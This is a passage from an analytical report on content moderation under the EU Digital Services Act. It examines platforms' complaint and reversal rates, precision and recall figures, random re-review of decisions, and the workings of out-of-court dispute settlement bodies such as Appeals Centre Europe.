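Facebook's matching counts have had no such test. They show orderly bookkeeping, but both counts could come from the same faulty log. A record that someone keeps of their own actions therefore needs to be checked against a source they don't control. Under the DSA, independent auditors are meant to provide this check, but the platforms choose them. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (DSA Observatory, 2025) reports that X hired another firm after its first auditor, FTI Consulting, wrote a relatively critical report. An AI agent's log has the same weakness. If the landlord's agent wrongly records that an enquirer withdrew and repeats this in its weekly summary, the log and the summary will agree, even though the enquirer's sent messages would show that she never withdrew.

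## Counting complaints and reversals

When Ana complains about her removed photograph, the platform counts her complaint in a total that it must publish. If it restores the photograph, it also counts a reversal. The reversal rate is the share of decided challenges in which the platform changed its original decision. The rate depends on what the platform counted and on what happened before anyone complained.

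### From decisions to reversals

TikTok's figures for July to December 2025 show how the numbers shrink along the way:

| Step | TikTok |
|---|---|
| Decisions made | 258.7 million |
| Decisions open to complaint | Not published |
| Complaints filed and decided | 15.4 million (one figure for both) |
| Decisions reversed | About 7.1 million |

Trujillo and colleagues took the number of decisions from TikTok's report, and it covers only actions TikTok took on its own initiative under its terms. The complaint figures come from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal compilation of the platforms' reports.

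The number of decisions open to complaint matters because users can challenge only the decisions they know about, as Mekić's case against X showed. A platform that notified nobody would receive almost no complaints, so its totals would look good even if many of its decisions were wrong.

The two-year figure from the European Commission, a 30% reversal rate on 165 million appeals, begins with the complaints. For the second half of 2025 alone, Maynard counts 45.3 million decided complaints and a reversal rate of 39.1%, including partial reversals. (Maynard's comparison doesn't include the reports for the first half of 2026.)

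| Service, second half of 2025 | Complaints (millions) | Reversed | Complaints per 1,000 actions | Reversals per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.82 | Not reported | – | – |
| TikTok | 15.41 | 46.2% | 60 | 28 |
| Instagram | 8.67 | 39.9% | 155 | 62 |
| YouTube | 7.01 | 9.6% | 90 | 9 |
| Facebook | 6.64 | 30.1% | 39 | 12 |
| Google Shopping | 2.26 | 90.3% | – | – |
| SHEIN | 0.51 | 93.5% | – | – |
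| Amazon | 0.43 | 67.1% | – | – |
| Snapchat | 0.13 | 11.8% | 7 | 1 |

The last two columns give complaints and reversals per thousand actions that each social network reported taking on its own initiative under its terms. These rates are rough because some complaints concern other kinds of decision or actions from an earlier half-year, but they still rank the networks differently from the reversal rate. TikTok has a higher reversal rate than Instagram, but Instagram reversed more than twice as many decisions per thousand actions because its users complained far more often. Facebook's reversal rate is three times YouTube's, yet the two reversed similar numbers per thousand actions.

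Google Search received more complaints than any other service, but Google published no outcomes for them. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, lists 9.4 million complaints about Search and its adverts, and also omits the outcomes without explanation. The reason may be that Article 15 of the DSA requires all providers to report how many complaints they received, but only online platforms to report what they decided, and a search engine may not count as an online platform.

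Maynard's overall reversal rate of 39.1% excludes Search. Counting Search's 17.8 million complaints as not reversed would lower the rate to 28%. The exclusion might explain part of the difference from the Commission's 30%, but the Commission doesn't describe how it treated complaints without an outcome, and its total probably covers mostly earlier half-years.

### Why the rates differ

Rates differ almost as much within one company as between companies. These are Google's own figures for the first half of 2025, counting only complaints that ended in a decision:

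| Google service | Complaints decided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 1,815,914 | 73% |
| Maps | 2,116,136 | 61% |
| YouTube, users' content | 441,121 | 56% |
| YouTube, adverts | 1,712,558 | 36% |
| Play | 24,692 | 29% |
| Several services at once, mainly closed accounts | 566,458 | 7% |

The kind of decision probably explains much of this. A seller can often settle a dispute about a product listing with one fact, such as the correct brand. A company usually closes an account after a serious breach or several smaller ones, so a second reviewer has more evidence against the user. On YouTube, most reversals concerned limits on payments for videos. Creators have income at stake in these decisions, and Google encourages them to complain when they think its systems made a mistake.

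Google says it may reverse a decision because the user supplied more information or because it reviewed the content again. If a shop sends in a licence that Google had never seen, the change counts as a reversal even though the first decision may have been reasonable at the time. Google counts a complaint as "decision omitted" if the user withdrew it, if it needed no decision, or if the user edited the content so that it no longer breaks the rules. These made up a quarter of the closed complaints about Play, and including them in the total lowers Play's reversal rate from 29% to 22%.

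Platforms also differ in what they count as a complaint. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, reported that it approved 43% of user appeals in the first half of 2025. Excluding duplicates, which made up 19% of appeals, the rate was 52%. Automattic also received 161 appeals about its handling of users' reports and approved none. It classed 159 of these as invalid, typically because they contained a new report or appeal instead of disputing an earlier decision.

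YouTube's reversal rate fell so abruptly that a change in counting is a likely cause. In the first half of 2025, Google received 2.2 million complaints about YouTube's content and adverts and reversed about 867,000 decisions, a rate of 40%. In the second half, complaints rose to 7.0 million and reversals fell to about 670,000, a rate of 9.6%. Stricter reviewing could explain the fall in reversals, but not the tripling of complaints. The common reporting format took effect between the two periods, so YouTube may have begun to count complaints that it used to leave out. It may also have received many more complaints that had little chance of success.

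Overall rates are a very poor guide to what happens when people report harmful content and the platform leaves it up. On YouTube, these people made only about 1% of the complaints about users' content in the first half of 2025. HateAid, a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse, tested how platforms treat them. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament (Arimont, 2026), reports that 24% of HateAid's complaints about refusals to remove content succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. A campaigning group's test cases aren't a random sample, but they cover users whom the large totals hide.

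Finally, a platform can be too generous or too strict when it reviews its own decisions. A marketplace loses sales while a listing is down, so it may restore products after a quick look. But a careless reviewer who rejects every complaint can produce a reversal rate as low as Snapchat's. The totals don't separate the mistakes SHEIN corrected from the complaints it accepted without proper review. Counting how many restored listings the platform removed again within a few months for the same reason would help tell them apart.

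### Meta's complaint form

Instagram and Facebook reversed about 5.5 million decisions in the second half of 2025. Yet in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that people who appealed on either network couldn't explain why they disagreed or supply evidence. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) gives the example of a user who needs to attach a document to prove they own a Facebook page. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* adds that the Irish regulator had passed dozens of user complaints to the investigation. Meta denied breaking the law and pointed to changes it had already made to its appeals process.

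If the Commission was right, Ana could have asked Facebook to look again at her photograph but couldn't have told it that the knife was an antique and not for sale. Most of Meta's reversals must then have come from a second look at the same material, unlike reversals at a marketplace that asks the seller for documents.

Meta has agreed to change the form. The European Commission announced on 30 November 2026 that the company's commitments had become legally binding and that Meta has four months to implement them (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will get a text box for their explanation and will be able to attach up to three files. It also reports that Meta will put its tool for reporting illegal content within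 two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, and will fill in the link and the name of a signed-in user automatically.

These changes will alter Meta's figures even if the quality of its first decisions does not change. Reviewers should reverse more decisions when they receive facts they lacked before. The number of complaints could rise or fall, since some people will give up at an empty text box and others will complain because they can finally make their case. Easier reporting will probably bring more reports, more refusals and so more complaints about refusals. The deadline is the end of March 2027, midway through a reporting period. Unless Meta finishes early, July to December 2027 will be the first full half-year under the new form, and comparing its reversal rate with the 2025 rate would partly measure the effect of the text box.

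The commitments cover what users can submit, but not what Meta does with it. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 cases of alleged online censorship across Europe this year, wants Meta to explain who will examine the attached files and what role automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press Meta for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful account suspensions. Ströbele Romero suspects that Meta already automates much of its complaint handling, but offers no direct evidence from inside the company.

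### Whether a person decides

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Human involvement could range from a person reading the complaint, looking at the post and deciding, to a person checking a weekly sample of complaints that software has decided. The weekly check provides some supervision, but software alone would still decide nearly every case, which seems to conflict with the rule. Many arrangements fall in between, such as a reviewer who sees the software's recommendation and approves it with one click.

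The published totals show little about human review, because Article 15 doesn't require platforms to report how many complaints a person read. Google's median time to handle a complaint in the first half of 2025 was under a day for every service with published times except Maps, which took two days, but either a large staff or a program could achieve those times. Arimont asked the Commission in January 2026 how it checks and enforces Article 20(6).

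An outsider can at least estimate how much time the staff have:

*Minutes per complaint = moderators × minutes each works × share of time spent on complaints ÷ number of complaints*

Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, 64 more than in the previous half-year, so it had 3,674 in the second half of 2025. If each of those 3,674 moderators works 900 hours (54,000 minutes) in six months, together they have about 198 million minutes for 15.4 million complaints.

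| Share of working time spent on complaints | Minutes per complaint |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12.9 |
| 50% | 6.4 |
| 25% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 1.3 |

The top row is impossible because moderators also make first decisions. TikTok removed about 104 million posts in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, so a person was involved in about 6 million removals. Moderators must also have looked at many posts that they left up, so a few minutes per complaint is a fair guess. That is enough time to watch a short video and compare it with a rule, but not to study three attached documents in another language. The 6,354 moderators TikTok reported in October 2024 could have spent up to 22 minutes on each complaint if they had received the same number.

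The calculation works less well for companies that report their staff worldwide. YouTube had more than 8,600 full-time-equivalent moderators in mid-2025. That would allow up to 66 minutes for each EU complaint in the following half-year, but they also serve the rest of the world. X states that its 1,275 moderators handle both first reports and complaints and aren't assigned specifically to the EU. An average also hides shortages in particular languages. Google listed no moderators for Bulgarian on Maps, Play or Shopping, though its reviewers sometimes use translation tools.

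So the arithmetic doesn't show that TikTok breaks Article 20(6). It could identify a platform whose staff would have only a few seconds per complaint. In other cases an auditor needs the review logs, which should show who opened each complaint, how long they had it open, and how often they departed from the software's recommendation.

### Suspending people who complain too often

Platforms can save reviewers' time by refusing to process some users' complaints. If a user frequently submits manifestly unfounded complaints, Article 23 requires the platform to stop processing them for a reasonable period after a warning. Maynard counts 1,654,304 such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube reported 1,516,915. All the very large platforms together reported only 438 suspensions for unfounded reports of illegal content.

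In the first half of 2025, Google listed the number of suspended users on YouTube as not applicable because YouTube did not restrict users' ability to complain. For adverts on YouTube, however, Google listed 114,362 complaints that it had suspended or not processed. If YouTube's later total includes entries like these, it partly counts complaints rather than people, and Maynard's conclusion that platforms suspend far more people for bad appeals than for bad reports may overstate the gap. The figures also omit other limits on complaining. Google reported no suspensions on Maps and Play because neither service lets users complain repeatedly.

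The case for suspensions is that reviewers have limited time and complaining is free. A spammer with a thousand accounts can appeal every removal, and each appeal delays somebody like Ana. If each of YouTube's 1.5 million suspensions prevented a single three-minute review, the saving would equal the work of about 84 people for half a year, or 1% of YouTube's moderators. If each prevented ten reviews, the saving would equal the work of about 840 people, which would be a stronger argument for suspensions.

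However, the company that made the disputed decisions also judges which complaints are unfounded. If a faulty classifier repeatedly flags a creator's videos, the creator will complain often, and may lose often if the reviewers trust the classifier. Suspending that creator removes the person most likely to reveal the fault. Google closes a suspended user's complaints without assessing them, so even valid complaints fail. The risk of a wrongful suspension is greater when the complaint form leaves no room for an explanation, because a reviewer then has little basis for calling a complaint manifestly unfounded.

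A narrower limit on complaints would keep most of the benefit. A platform could refuse repeated complaints about the same decision but always hear the first complaint about a new one, at least when it has closed an account or cut off someone's income. It could also have reviewers assess a random sample of the complaints it would otherwise close unread, and it could publish how many should have succeeded.

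## Working out what a reversal rate says about errors

A reversal rate of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of a platform's decisions were wrong. Users choose which decisions to challenge, so the rate describes only the cases they picked. The error rate is the share of all decisions that were wrong under a stated standard, including those nobody challenged. Two invented platforms show how far apart the two rates can be:

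| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Complaints | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reversals | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| **Reversal rate** | **40%** | **40%** |
| Wrong decisions | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| **Error rate** | **0.5%** | **20%** |

Platform A could be a marketplace, where sellers lose money on a removed listing and nearly always complain if the removal was wrong. Platform B could be a social network that shows some posts to fewer people, which most users never notice.

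The reversal rate can also change while the errors stay the same. If another 30,000 of Platform A's users complained without good grounds, its rate would fall from 40% to 10%.

Maynard calls the reversal rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate", but the same transparency reports contain more direct measures. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, compares the problem to the "dark figure" in crime statistics, the crimes that nobody reports. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that Meta blocked at least somewhat more innocent material, but doesn't calculate an error rate, because some people and groups appeal much more readily than others.

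### The minimum number of errors

Reversals can still show that a platform made at least a certain number of mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, work out this minimum. All three are at Meta. In a set of D decisions, R is the number that the platform reversed after complaints, and F is the number that were wrong, which nobody knows. The share of reversals that did not concede a real error is ε (epsilon). Then:

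*F ≥ (1 − ε)R*

Suppose a platform reverses 100 decisions, ten of them as goodwill gestures. Then ε is 10%, and at least 90 decisions were wrong. If thousands of other users wrongly lost posts and didn't complain, the true number is far above 90, but 90 is still a valid lower bound. An estimate of the error rate is less reliable because it depends on the people who complain being similar to those who don't.

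The bound holds under three main conditions. The reversals must come from the same cohort, meaning that each one undoes one of the D decisions and the platform counts it only once. The reviewer must have the same evidence as the first decision-maker, because new evidence doesn't make the first decision wrong. The reviewer must also apply the same standard, which rules out a policy of restoring posts whenever there is doubt. The ε term can account for some exceptions to the conditions on evidence and standards, but a mismatched cohort can invalidate the whole comparison.

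If a reviewer makes the opposite mistake and wrongly rejects Ana's complaint, R is one too low, but the minimum still holds. However, "wrong" here means wrong under the platform's own rules. If those rules ban every picture of a knife, removing her photograph counts as correct.

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that removes 1,000,000 posts, reverses 47,000 of the removals, and aims to have no more than 3% of removals be wrong. If every reversal corrected a real error, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. The platform could object that it made some of the reversals out of goodwill. But to meet the 3% limit, at most 30,000 of the reversals could have corrected real errors, so at least 17,000, or 36.2% of all reversals, would have to have been made for other reasons. A reader who finds that share implausible can conclude that the platform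 missed its target without knowing ε.

The check can also give an early warning. If all the reversals are genuine, the 30,001st shows that the platform has missed its target, with about a third of the reversals still to come.

The check can never show that a platform met its target. If users could challenge only 2% of decisions, reversals could never reach 3% of all decisions, however bad the decisions were. A platform can also keep the number of reversals low by rejecting more complaints. The paper is theoretical and uses no platform's data, so it doesn't show how often the check would detect a missed target.

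### Trying the check on published figures

TikTok reported a precision of 0.976 for the second half of 2025. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, so this implies that 2.4% were wrong. After complaints, it reversed about 7.12 million decisions in the same half-year. The result depends on which count of its actions goes underneath:

| Count of TikTok's actions | Actions (millions) | Reversals as a share | ε needed to reach 2.4% |
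|---|---|---|---|
| Own-initiative actions in its report | 258.7 | 2.75% | 13% |
| The same actions in the database | 169.2 | 4.2% | 43% |
| Content removals | 112 | 6.4% | 62% |

In all three rows, TikTok appears to have reversed more decisions than its precision figure implies were wrong. The first row is the fairest comparison, because the count should include every decision users could have challenged. The database lacks many of the actions in TikTok's report, and a count of removals leaves out other restrictions, such as barring a video from the main feed.

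TikTok's removal count also depends on what it includes. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. The figure of 112 million for the second half comes from Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* and includes adverts, product listings and, for the first time, comments.

The gap in the first row is small: 7.12 million reversals against 6.21 million expected errors. It disappears if about 13% of the reversals were not admissions of error, which could easily be the case. Some users will have supplied new information, and Maynard's count includes partial reversals. Some complaints also come from people who reported a post that TikTok left up. If TikTok then removes the post, it corrects a missed violation, not a wrongful removal.

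The cohorts probably don't match either. Users have at least six months to complain, so some of the complaints TikTok decided between July and December concerned actions from the spring. The precision figure also covers only "automated enforcement decisions", in TikTok's wording as quoted by Social Media Today, while users can also challenge decisions made by people. TikTok labelled 91% of its database rows as fully automated. If the same share of the 258.7 million actions was automated, a 2.4% error rate would mean 5.65 million errors among them. The remaining 1.47 million reversals would equal 6.3% of the actions that involved a person, which is believable if people handle the harder cases.

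The same calculation for the other networks with published figures produces a larger gap at Instagram:

| Network | Wrong, according to its precision | Reversals as a share of reported actions |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 3% | 6.2% |
| TikTok | 2.4% | 2.75% |
| Facebook | 4% | 1.2% |
| YouTube | 14% (users' content), 4% (adverts) | 0.9% (both together) |
| Snapchat | 6% | 0.1% |

For Instagram's two figures to be consistent, about half of its reversals would have to be something other than an admission of error. New evidence is an unlikely explanation, because the European Commission preliminarily found that Instagram's complaint form had no place to submit it. More likely, the 3% covers only part of what Instagram does. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts Instagram's worldwide precision at around 92% at the end of June 2026, which means about 8% of its actions were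 wrong, enough to account for the 6.2% reversed.

None of this proves that TikTok or Instagram broke a rule or missed a target. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the DSA requires platforms to disclose how accurate their systems were, but not to declare a target in advance. TikTok measured its 2.4% error rate after making the decisions and never promised to stay within it. If its decisions had been worse, a correct measurement would have produced a higher error rate, and the reversal rate would still have been below it. A conflict between the two figures therefore suggests that one of them is wrong or that they describe different decisions, but doesn't show that TikTok moderates badly.

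The first thing to check about the gap is how TikTok calculated its precision, which the common reporting format requires it to describe. TikTok (2023) said it judged its automated moderation by the outcomes of users' appeals. Precision calculated that way only restates the reversal count, so neither figure can be used to check the other, and a platform could raise its precision by rejecting more appeals. TikTok has probably changed its method since then, because it now also reports recall, which requires some count of the violations its software missed.

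### Accuracy, precision and recall

The common format requires all three measures for automated moderation:

| Measure | Calculation | What a low figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all decisions, including those to leave a post up | Many mistakes of either kind |
| Precision | Correct removals ÷ all removals | Many innocent posts removed |
| Recall | Correct removals ÷ all posts that break the rules | Many violations missed |

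The DSA mentions only "accuracy" and a "possible rate of error". Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that regulators should interpret this language as precision and recall. They link precision to freedom of expression and recall to protection from discriminatory content. Literal accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare, because if one post in a hundred breaks the rules, software that removes nothing is 99% accurate.

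Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures that the platforms reported for the second half of 2025, listed here from the lowest recall to the highest:

| Platform | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.0015 | 0.864 | 0.989 |
| Facebook | 0.52 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Instagram | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| LinkedIn | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Pinterest | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
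| TikTok | 0.938 | 0.976 | 0.918 |
| Snapchat | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| X | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| YouTube (adverts) | 0.9996 | 0.963 | 0.977 |

Facebook reported perfect accuracy even though, by its own recall figure, its software missed 48% of violations. Accuracy also counts the harmless posts that the software correctly left alone, and there are so many of these that the misses barely affect the figure.

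Taken literally, YouTube's recall of 0.0015 for users' content means that its software caught about one violation in 667. Its accuracy was still high, at 0.989, but if YouTube's three figures describe the same items, only about 1.1% of them broke the rules, and software that removed nothing would have been just as accurate. People may have removed many of the violations the software missed, so the recall figure doesn't show that YouTube left them up. The figure could also reflect an odd definition or a reporting error, since YouTube's recall for adverts is almost perfect and this part of its report gives ranges where the format requires averages.

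Snapchat reported a recall of 0.95, a precision of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.84, but these figures can't all describe the same decisions. If 1,000 posts broke the rules, a recall of 0.95 means the software would remove 950 of them and miss 50. A precision of 0.94 means it would also remove about 61 harmless posts. It would then be right about 950 of these 1,061 posts, an accuracy of 0.90, and counting the harmless posts it correctly left up would raise that figure. Snapchat may have measured accuracy on a different sample, or averaged across countries differently for each measure.

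TikTok reported an accuracy of 0.918, just above the minimum of 0.917 that the same calculation gives. If the three figures come from one test, that test contained hardly any harmless posts that the software correctly left up. TikTok would then have measured its recall of 0.938 on posts that were almost all violations, and these may be quite unlike its ordinary uploads.

Users' reports can set an upper limit on recall, much as reversals set a minimum number of wrongful removals. Suppose a platform correctly removes 1,000,000 posts, and users' reports then lead it to remove 140,000 more that it had wrongly left up. Its recall is at most 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or 87.7%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the count of correct removals must include posts removed by every route, because leaving one out makes the limit too low.

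### Estimating the errors nobody challenged

The bound leaves out the people who were wronged and never complained. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Schwemer (2024) made the closest earlier attempt to reason about errors from complaints. Schwemer observed that complaint counts understate errors and proposed estimating the share that users don't challenge. In its simplest form, the estimate divides the number of genuine reversals by the share of wrong decisions that end in one. For TikTok, treating all 7.12 million reversals as genuine, three guesses at that share give three very different results:

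| Share of wrong decisions that TikTok reversed | Wrong decisions (millions) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.1 | 2.8% |
| 50% | 14.2 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 71.2 | 28% |

Agarwal and colleagues avoid this step because the first row is enough to show that a platform missed a target, without guessing about the people who did not appeal. But someone deciding whether to trust TikTok's software needs to know whether it is wrong 3% or 28% of the time. Schwemer's question is more useful for that decision, if someone can measure the share.

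Capture–recapture would underestimate the total number of errors. Biologists use this method to count fish by marking those in one catch and seeing how many turn up in the next. Here the two catches would be the errors that users challenged and the errors that an audit found. The method assumes that the two catches are independent, but users are more likely to challenge a glaring mistake, and auditors are more likely to notice it. The overlap would therefore be larger than if the catches were independent, and a larger overlap gives a lower estimate.

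### What a random re-review adds

In a random re-review, people judge a sample of past decisions again, whether or not anyone complained about them. The sample includes decisions that users never noticed, didn't know they could object to, or gave up contesting, so it can provide an estimate of the total number of errors, while reversals provide only a minimum.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company estimates what share of the posts it acted on broke its rules. Reviewers label a sample of those posts as violating or not, and Meta publishes the result as a range with 95% confidence. Two people may review the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. The sample covers most but not all of the company's enforcement of its Community Standards.

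Meta published the first results in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Worldwide precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures cover the same mistakes, but the second is a share of hundreds of billions of posts, most of which Meta never acted on.

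A re-review can also supply the share of wrong decisions that Schwemer's estimate needs. Facebook reversed about 2 million decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025. That is about 29% of its mistakes if 4% of its 171.8 million reported actions were wrong, as its EU precision implies, or about 13% if 9% were wrong, as its latest worldwide figure implies. These figures are rough because the precision values may not cover the same actions as the complaints, but they narrow the range considerably.

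Measuring the error rate by reviewing a random sample of decisions is manageable. If the true rate is about 2.5%, a sample of 10,000 decisions is enough to estimate it to within about 0.3 percentage points. At three minutes per decision, the review would take 500 hours. By comparison, TikTok decided more than 15 million complaints in half a year.

A single sample can hide problems in smaller categories. Suppose a platform removes 200 million posts for spam with a precision of 99%, and 8 million for inciting violence with a precision of 80%. Applying the overall precision of 98.3% to the incitement removals gives an estimate of about 140,000 wrongful removals, when the true number is 1.6 million. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes the remedy, which is to measure precision for each kind of harm, multiply it by the number of removals of that kind, and add up the results.

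Recall is harder to measure, because reviewers have to find violations among posts that the platform left up. If two posts in a thousand are hate speech, reviewers checking posts at random will read about 500 for each one they find. Wei and colleagues propose using software to rank posts by how likely they are to break the rules. Reviewers then check more of the likely ones, and the calculation gives those posts less weight to correct for their overrepresentation. In simulations and on part of Reddit, they found that the method makes estimating recall much less work.

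Random re-review can miss errors that the reviewers share, however large the sample. Meta's reviewers apply Meta's rules, so if the software, the people who handle complaints and the people who check the sample all misread a rule in the same way, reversals will be low and measured precision high. Measuring errors also doesn't necessarily reduce them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of its draft opinions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often cases came back after a further appeal.

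Rereading a random sample of decisions catches the mistakes that complaints are least likely to reveal. A letting agency whose AI agent handles thousands of enquiries might receive no complaints because people don't know that the agent removed them from a list. If one in ten of the enquiries marked "withdrawn" is a mistake, someone who rereads 50 of them at random will almost certainly find at least one.

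## Learning from independent dispute bodies

Every reviewer described so far works for the platform, including the people who re-check random samples of its decisions. If Facebook rejects Ana's complaint, she can get an outside opinion from a dispute settlement body. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven certified bodies. Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin and User Rights in Berlin have released enough figures to show where disputes succeed and fail.

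Neither is a neutral source on its own value. Appeals Centre Europe also has a link to Meta, whose platforms Facebook and Instagram account for more than 80% of its eligible disputes. According to Tech Policy Press, it started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded.

### From filing to outcome

Ana would fill in a short online form. Staff at Appeals Centre Europe would check that her dispute was within its scope and then ask Facebook for the photograph. Reviewers would decide whether the removal was consistent with Facebook's own rules and send their ruling to both sides. If Facebook didn't supply the photograph within 30 days, the reviewers could issue a default decision in Ana's favor. Facebook would then choose whether to follow the ruling.

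Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026:

| Stage | Disputes | How a user can fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | Over 24,000 | Never learns that the body exists |
| Eligible | 12,400 | Dispute is out of scope or lacks information |
| Decided | 10,285 | Still waiting (the average was 65 days) |
| Decided after seeing the content | 2,907 | Platform doesn't supply it |
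| Decided against the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | Reviewers agree with the platform |
| Carried out | Unknown | Platform refuses or doesn't reply |

Only about one filed dispute in eight led to a ruling by someone who had seen the content.

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, produced by outside researchers and released on 13 November 2026, finds problems at most of these stages. The five problem areas are how platforms tell users about the dispute bodies, which decisions are eligible, how the two sides exchange case information, what fees the bodies charge, and whether platforms implement the rulings. According to the Commission's summary, the study recommends shared best practices, structured cooperation and more transparency across all five areas, as well as specific measures in each area for dispute bodies,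 platforms and regulators.

The study concludes that the system works but is still developing, and that it depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, compatible technology and cooperation in good faith. It doesn't evaluate whether any very large platform complies with Article 21, so it isn't a finding that Meta or YouTube broke the law. The Commission is also evaluating the whole DSA. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that this evaluation, which opened for comments on 4 December, will cover dispute settlement.

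Many users never reach the first stage. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by ten of the bodies, describes one platform's notice after an internal review. The user has to click "Information for people in the EU", read a banner about other rights, and follow another link to the Commission's website.

### Which disputes count

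Appeals Centre Europe turned away almost half of its disputes, and so did User Rights, which declared 4,281 of 8,749 inadmissible in 2025. Some of these limits are the bodies' own choice. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't handle copyright, impersonation or hacked accounts, for example. But Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that about half of the rejections at User Rights concerned matters outside Article 21 itself. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software.)

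Platforms also dispute what the article covers. It applies to decisions that a user's information is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, so some platforms refuse to take part when they say they acted on a user's "behaviour". The ODS Network accepts this in some cases, such as a suspension for logging in from a blocked device. It objects when a platform uses the word for repeatedly posting prohibited content, because each strike against the account came from a particular post. It says the behaviour argument has kept thousands of cases out of review.

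The distinction is reasonable, but only the platform knows what triggered the suspension. The refusals the Network reproduces contain no facts about the accounts. One cites "account integrity and authenticity policies", and the Network points out that Meta has no single policy of that name. If a dispute body had to accept such a reply, the platform could end any case against itself by labelling the suspension a certain way.

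Platforms make a similar argument about restrictions that have expired. In the Network's example, a user discussed an election candidate in a post on 25 November. The platform removed the post the next day, restored it on 3 December, two days after the vote, and then argued that no dispute remained. Although there was nothing left to restore, a strike from the removal could still count towards a later suspension. Accepting the argument would also let a platform avoid outside review by keeping its restrictions short.

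### When the platform doesn't supply the evidence

A reviewer's chance of seeing the content depends heavily on the type of dispute. These are Appeals Centre Europe's figures, with the number of decisions on accounts worked out by subtraction:

| Dispute about | Decisions | Content reviewed | Against the platform after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content the platform left up | Over 3,200 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
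| Content the platform removed | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended accounts | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

If a platform sends nothing, reviewers can usually still open the user's link to content that was left up. They can't do that for a removed photograph or a suspended account. The review rate is about two thirds for content left up, one third for removed content and under 3% for suspended accounts, where users often have the most to lose. A suspended user can lose their contacts, their photographs and sometimes their income.

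Meta accounts for most of the missing evidence on suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe had more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts and received the content for fewer than 100 of them. The Centre normally asks for the last post that led to the suspension. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send the text of the user's profile instead.

Some platforms may really be unable to find the post. Eder and colleagues say that some have trouble tracking a decision through their own systems. A suspended user may be locked out of the account that contains the post, and so can't help much. HateAid (2025) found that platforms' replies to users lacked reference numbers, which makes it harder to follow up on a decision. The ODS Network wants platforms to put a unique case number in every notice, and the platforms' association, the Digital Trust & Safety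 Partnership, has drafted a proposal for one. Case numbers would also help show whether a platform can't find a decision or is unwilling to, because a numbered decision should be easy to find.

Data protection is another reason platforms give. In the Appeals Centre's first reporting period, YouTube supplied no content, and the Centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. Black Belt News Network quotes YouTube's reply that the Centre lacked the "privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing user data. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first pieces of content, which suggests the objection was at least partly about practical arrangements. Users had no full review while the two negotiated.

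Privacy is a much stronger objection when reviewers ask for other people's material than when they ask for the user's own post. Ana has asked the body to look at her photograph, and the caption might show that she isn't selling the knife. But the ODS Network says that judging a comment may require the whole thread and the video it discusses. It argues that EU data protection law permits platforms to share this material because they have a legal duty to cooperate, but platforms doubt that the law is so clear.

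For a suspension after repeated violations, the Network wants the platform to supply every post that led to a strike, with the rule it broke and the date of the strike. This is more than Appeals Centre Europe now requests, and it is a better test of the suspension because reviewers who see only the last post can't tell whether the earlier strikes were justified.

### What the percentages count

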